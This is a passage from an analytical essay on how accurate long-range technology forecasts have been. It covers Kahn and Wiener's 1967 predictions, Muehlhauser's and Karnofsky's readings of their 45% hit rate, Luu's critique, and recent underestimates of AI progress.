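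Whether a forecast counts as a success can depend on the grading rule. Suppose someone in 1967 had forecast home video recorders for the year 2000. The 30% rule would require the recorders to arrive between about 1990 and 2010, so their actual arrival in the 1970s would make the forecast a failure. Albright's panel and Kott and Perconti's judges could both count it as a success. An innovation that arrived in 2008 would pass the 30% rule but miss Albright's deadline. Mullins made an exception for forecasts that gave a range of years, requiring the event to fall within that range. If one reads Kahn and Wiener's "last third of the twentieth century" as such a range, her rule and Albright's deadline give the same result in both examples.

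## How AI forecasters have used the result

Staff at Open Philanthropy brought Albright's study into debates on AI forecasting. Muehlhauser wrote his 2016 evaluation of Kahn and Wiener's list to learn how far a grantmaker could trust long-range forecasts when deciding what to fund. In a companion study from the same month, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, he asked whether people should adjust their AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability) to account for patterns in earlier ones.

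### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and overconfident if fewer happen. Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities for individual forecasts, so Muehlhauser inferred their confidence from two remarks about the lists as a whole.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of the hundred innovations, one could find a responsible opinion that it had a "great likelihood" of success before 2000, and usually long before. They added that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true, whereas Albright's panel counted about 45. He calls this extreme overconfidence, substantially worse than is typical of untrained people answering general-knowledge questions or pundits forecasting politics a few years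 ahead.

The other remark concerns the twenty-five less likely possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". An even-money bet has odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. Multiplying or dividing the odds by five gives the two ends of the range:

5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 83% and 1 / (1 + 5) ≈ 17%.

Kahn and Wiener therefore thought that "true" artificial intelligence, the first entry in that table, had a 17% to 83% chance of arriving by 2000. Muehlhauser reasons that if a "less likely" innovation could have a chance as high as 83%, each of the hundred innovations must have had a higher one.

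The arithmetic is correct, but the last step is open to doubt. Kahn and Wiener may have meant the factor of five as a loose spread around even odds, with some overlap between the two tables. They could have given the typical "less likely" possibility a 50% chance and the typical item among the hundred a 75% chance, and still called the difference substantial.

Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading of the first remark, partly because he finds it hard to imagine anyone expecting nearly all of such radical and specific forecasts to succeed. Kahn and Wiener may have agreed only that 90–95% of the innovations had a great likelihood of success, where "great likelihood" meant something like 65–90%. He does not calculate the hit rate this implies. At the low end, 90 forecasts with a 65% chance give 58.5 expected hits if the other ten had no chance. At the high end, 95 forecasts with a 90% chance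 give 85.5, plus about three more if the other five had chances just under 65%.

| Reading | Expected hits among the hundred | Shortfall if 45 came true |
|---|---|---|
| They expected 90–95% to come true | 90–95 | 45–50 |
| Each had a chance above 83% | More than 83 | More than 38 |
| They agreed that 90–95% had a "great likelihood" | About 59–89 | About 14–44 |

Kahn and Wiener look overconfident in every row, but in the last row that depends on how the forecasts are graded. If Hines's close calls count as hits, his hit rate rises to 74%, which is well within the milder range but still below 83%. Muehlhauser prefers the stronger reading because of the remark about even-money bets. He also says he has seen no sign that Kahn and Wiener had practised calibration or knew the research on it.

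He treats the hundred forecasts as one group, but Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence varied widely by field. If they were about 85% confident in every forecast, they were close to well calibrated on computing, where about 80% of their forecasts were right. Nearly all of the overconfidence came from the other eight fields.

### What to compare a 45% hit rate with

Calibration does not measure how much a forecaster knows. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated, and someone who predicts only obvious things can be right every time. Judging Kahn and Wiener's foresight would require a baseline that is missing, such as a 1967 poll of experts.

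Kahn and Wiener's 45% hit rate can't be compared with chance, so it is wrong to call it "worse than a coin toss". They chose their own hundred innovations from an unlimited supply of ideas, and nobody knows what share of an equally ambitious list would have come true if someone had picked it at random. The psychologist Philip Tetlock could make the comparison in his long study of expert political judgement because he gave his experts fixed sets of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. A random guesser would get a third of those questions right.

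By 2019, when he published *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser doubted that such gradings could teach him much. He had searched for systematic studies of how accurate long-range forecasts had been and found only a few, including Albright's. He thought they shared many of the same weaknesses, such as vague wording, which had divided Albright's panel, and the lack of a baseline.

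Forecasters seldom put numbers on their confidence. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but overconfident if they claimed 90%. Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception, because two of their remarks allow a rough comparison of confidence with accuracy for the list as a whole. But they did not say which of the hundred forecasts they were surest of, so nobody can check whether those did better than the rest.

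Muehlhauser also suspected that most long-range forecasters had little reason to try to be accurate. Many of the exercises he examined seemed to have no definite plan for checking the results, and he found no sign that anyone connected with the best-known ones had ever checked. Kahn died in 1983, seventeen years before his forecasts came due. Albright's explanation for the success of the computing forecasts is also uncertain, because without a controlled experiment it is hard to tell which factors made some forecasts more accurate than others.

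Even a flawless study might not have shown Open Philanthropy how far to trust its own forecasts. Many of its staff had spent hours on calibration training and knew to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, which should make them more accurate than earlier forecasters. But they usually wrote their forecasts quickly, while filling in a form about a proposed grant, and often too vaguely to grade. Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's study came closest to what he needed, but when Tetlock published it in 2005, only a few of his ten-year forecasts and none of his twenty-five-year forecasts had come due.

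Muehlhauser tried to fill the gap by commissioning Mullins's 2018 study of long-term forecasts. Mullins registered her plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the results. Muehlhauser found her results hard to learn from too, and her attempt to compare the forecasts with random guesses did not convince him. Open Philanthropy decided to keep making its own long-range forecasts with explicit probabilities, so that it might eventually learn from them.

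### Karnofsky's more favourable reading

Karnofsky took a different view of the same 45% in June 2022, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The economist Tyler Cowen had raised a common objection, asking how well past thinkers had predicted the future if one doesn't pick out those who became famous for being right.

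To answer it, Karnofsky asked the research firm Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and graded each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Karnofsky kept only predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, a range comparable to Kahn and Wiener's. He left the in-between group out of his hit rates, but the last column below counts it as misses.

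| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if the ambiguous group counts as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its time, a rough substitute for the missing baseline. On the harder predictions, Asimov was right 48% of the time and Clarke 58%, but Heinlein got only one of seventeen right. However, the difficulty ratings were guesses made decades later, and a prediction can look more obvious once it has come true. Karnofsky called Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad.

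He saw Kahn and Wiener as part of the same pattern. People often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right, he wrote, but sometimes present them with a confidence that makes them look foolish later. He thought past forecasters were overconfident but still able to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of success. He suspected that they were overconfident partly because few people in their day were expected to state their uncertainty in numbers.

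People can prepare for an event without being sure it will happen. Karnofsky argues that even if forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world profoundly, are no better than Asimov's, an approximately 50% chance of being right is enough to take them seriously. He expects them to be better because the science-fiction writers mostly guessed with little analysis, while AI forecasters have surveyed hundreds of researchers and spent thousands of hours weighing arguments.

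His separation of the two faults is sound, and Muehlhauser's argument is consistent with it. Applying one list's hit rate to another is harder to justify. The 45% is an average over forecasts as different as satellite television and human hibernation, so it is little help in judging any one forecast unless one knows which of them it resembles. Karnofsky accepts that there is no clear benchmark for a "fine" record and that others could reasonably judge the same predictions differently.

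### Luu's objection

Luu did judge Kurzweil's predictions differently, giving them a hit rate of 7%. In *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* (September 2022), Linch summarized Luu's essay as arguing, against Karnofsky, that futurists have a bad record overall and that this counts against current attempts at long-range prediction. Luu did not grade Kahn and Wiener, but the essay includes Karnofsky's assessment of them in a list of other people's evaluations. Kurzweil is the only futurist on that list whom Luu also graded.

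Luu complains that Karnofsky's hit rates leave out near misses, which Luu would count as misses. The table's last column shows the most this could change the rates, because some predictions in the ambiguous group really were ambiguous rather than near misses. Luu also thinks Arb gave credit for statements too vague to be wrong, including one that something "may well" happen. None of the well-known futurists Luu graded had a hit rate above 10%.

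Albright's panel counted innovations that had not yet arrived as failures, so the complaint about near misses does not affect the figure for Kahn and Wiener. However, the figure is open to the complaint about vagueness, because several of the hundred forecasts were nearly impossible to get wrong.

Luu's more serious objection is to the claim that today's AI forecasts rest on better methods. One of Karnofsky's main sources is *Bio Anchors*, a report for Open Philanthropy that estimates when enough computing power will be available to train transformative AI. Luu points out that the report's estimate depends heavily on how much computing power a dollar will buy. Its model gives a 34% chance of transformative AI if computers stop improving after 2025, and 88% if computing power becomes unlimited and free. Luu says that the figure for future hardware was a guess by someone without deep expertise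 in chips, and that putting a probability on the result does not make it more reliable.

This is a good reason to distrust precise dates from such a model. It weakens Karnofsky's practical conclusion less, because even a 34% chance would justify preparing. But Luu considers 34% too high for a world where computers no longer improve, so he and Karnofsky also disagree about the model itself.

Albright's study seems to have had little influence elsewhere in the field. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, does not appear to have cited it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) describes experts as generally poor predictors in many areas, but says the group had not investigated how poor.

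### What the computing result offers AI forecasters now

AI runs on computers, so a forecaster might hope that AI forecasts will share the better record of computing forecasts. Albright advised looking for technologies with sustained trends in capability and cost, and AI has several such trends. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, a 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

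*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in their 1995 textbook on AI. By extending the line, they correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider this an exception, since most AI forecasts have not been very effective. They suggest that the others failed because they had much less specific targets, usually machine intelligence in general, which has no accepted measure.

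Russell and Norvig had a trend in chess ability itself, and they knew what rating a program needed to beat Kasparov. A trend in computing power tracks only an input to AI systems, so a forecaster also has to guess how much computing power a given ability requires, as *Bio Anchors* attempts to do. Kahn and Wiener had an easier task with many of their computing forecasts, because the main uncertainty was how cheap computers would become.

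Recent figures show how loosely trends in computing power and AI capabilities can be connected. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown considerably more slowly since. Yet Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities have risen faster since late 2024, when AI companies introduced models that reason through a problem before answering. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above even the faster trend. Total computing power was still growing quickly, so it may well have contributed to these gains, but someone who relied on chip sales alone might have expected progress to slow.

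The forecaster also has to choose which trend to extend, and from when. Extending the sixfold growth of 2023 for three years gives a 216-fold increase, while extending growth of 2.5-fold a year gives about 16-fold. The choice of measure also matters. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold.

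The writer Benjamin Todd ran into this problem with his own forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that most had been too cautious. The public and the superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

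| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
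| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

The last row has the largest error. The researchers answered in December 2024, when the growth in computing power was obvious, and their median date was about 28 years after OpenAI published its solution. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, and he could not have estimated the size of that gap from any trend in computing power.

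These errors run in the opposite direction from most of Kahn and Wiener's. They fit Kay's view that simple projection would have underestimated electronics. But Todd's forecasts looked at most a few years ahead, so they are weak evidence about forecasts for the 2050s. People who underestimated progress for eighteen months also may not continue to do so.

The forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he judges that they were right.
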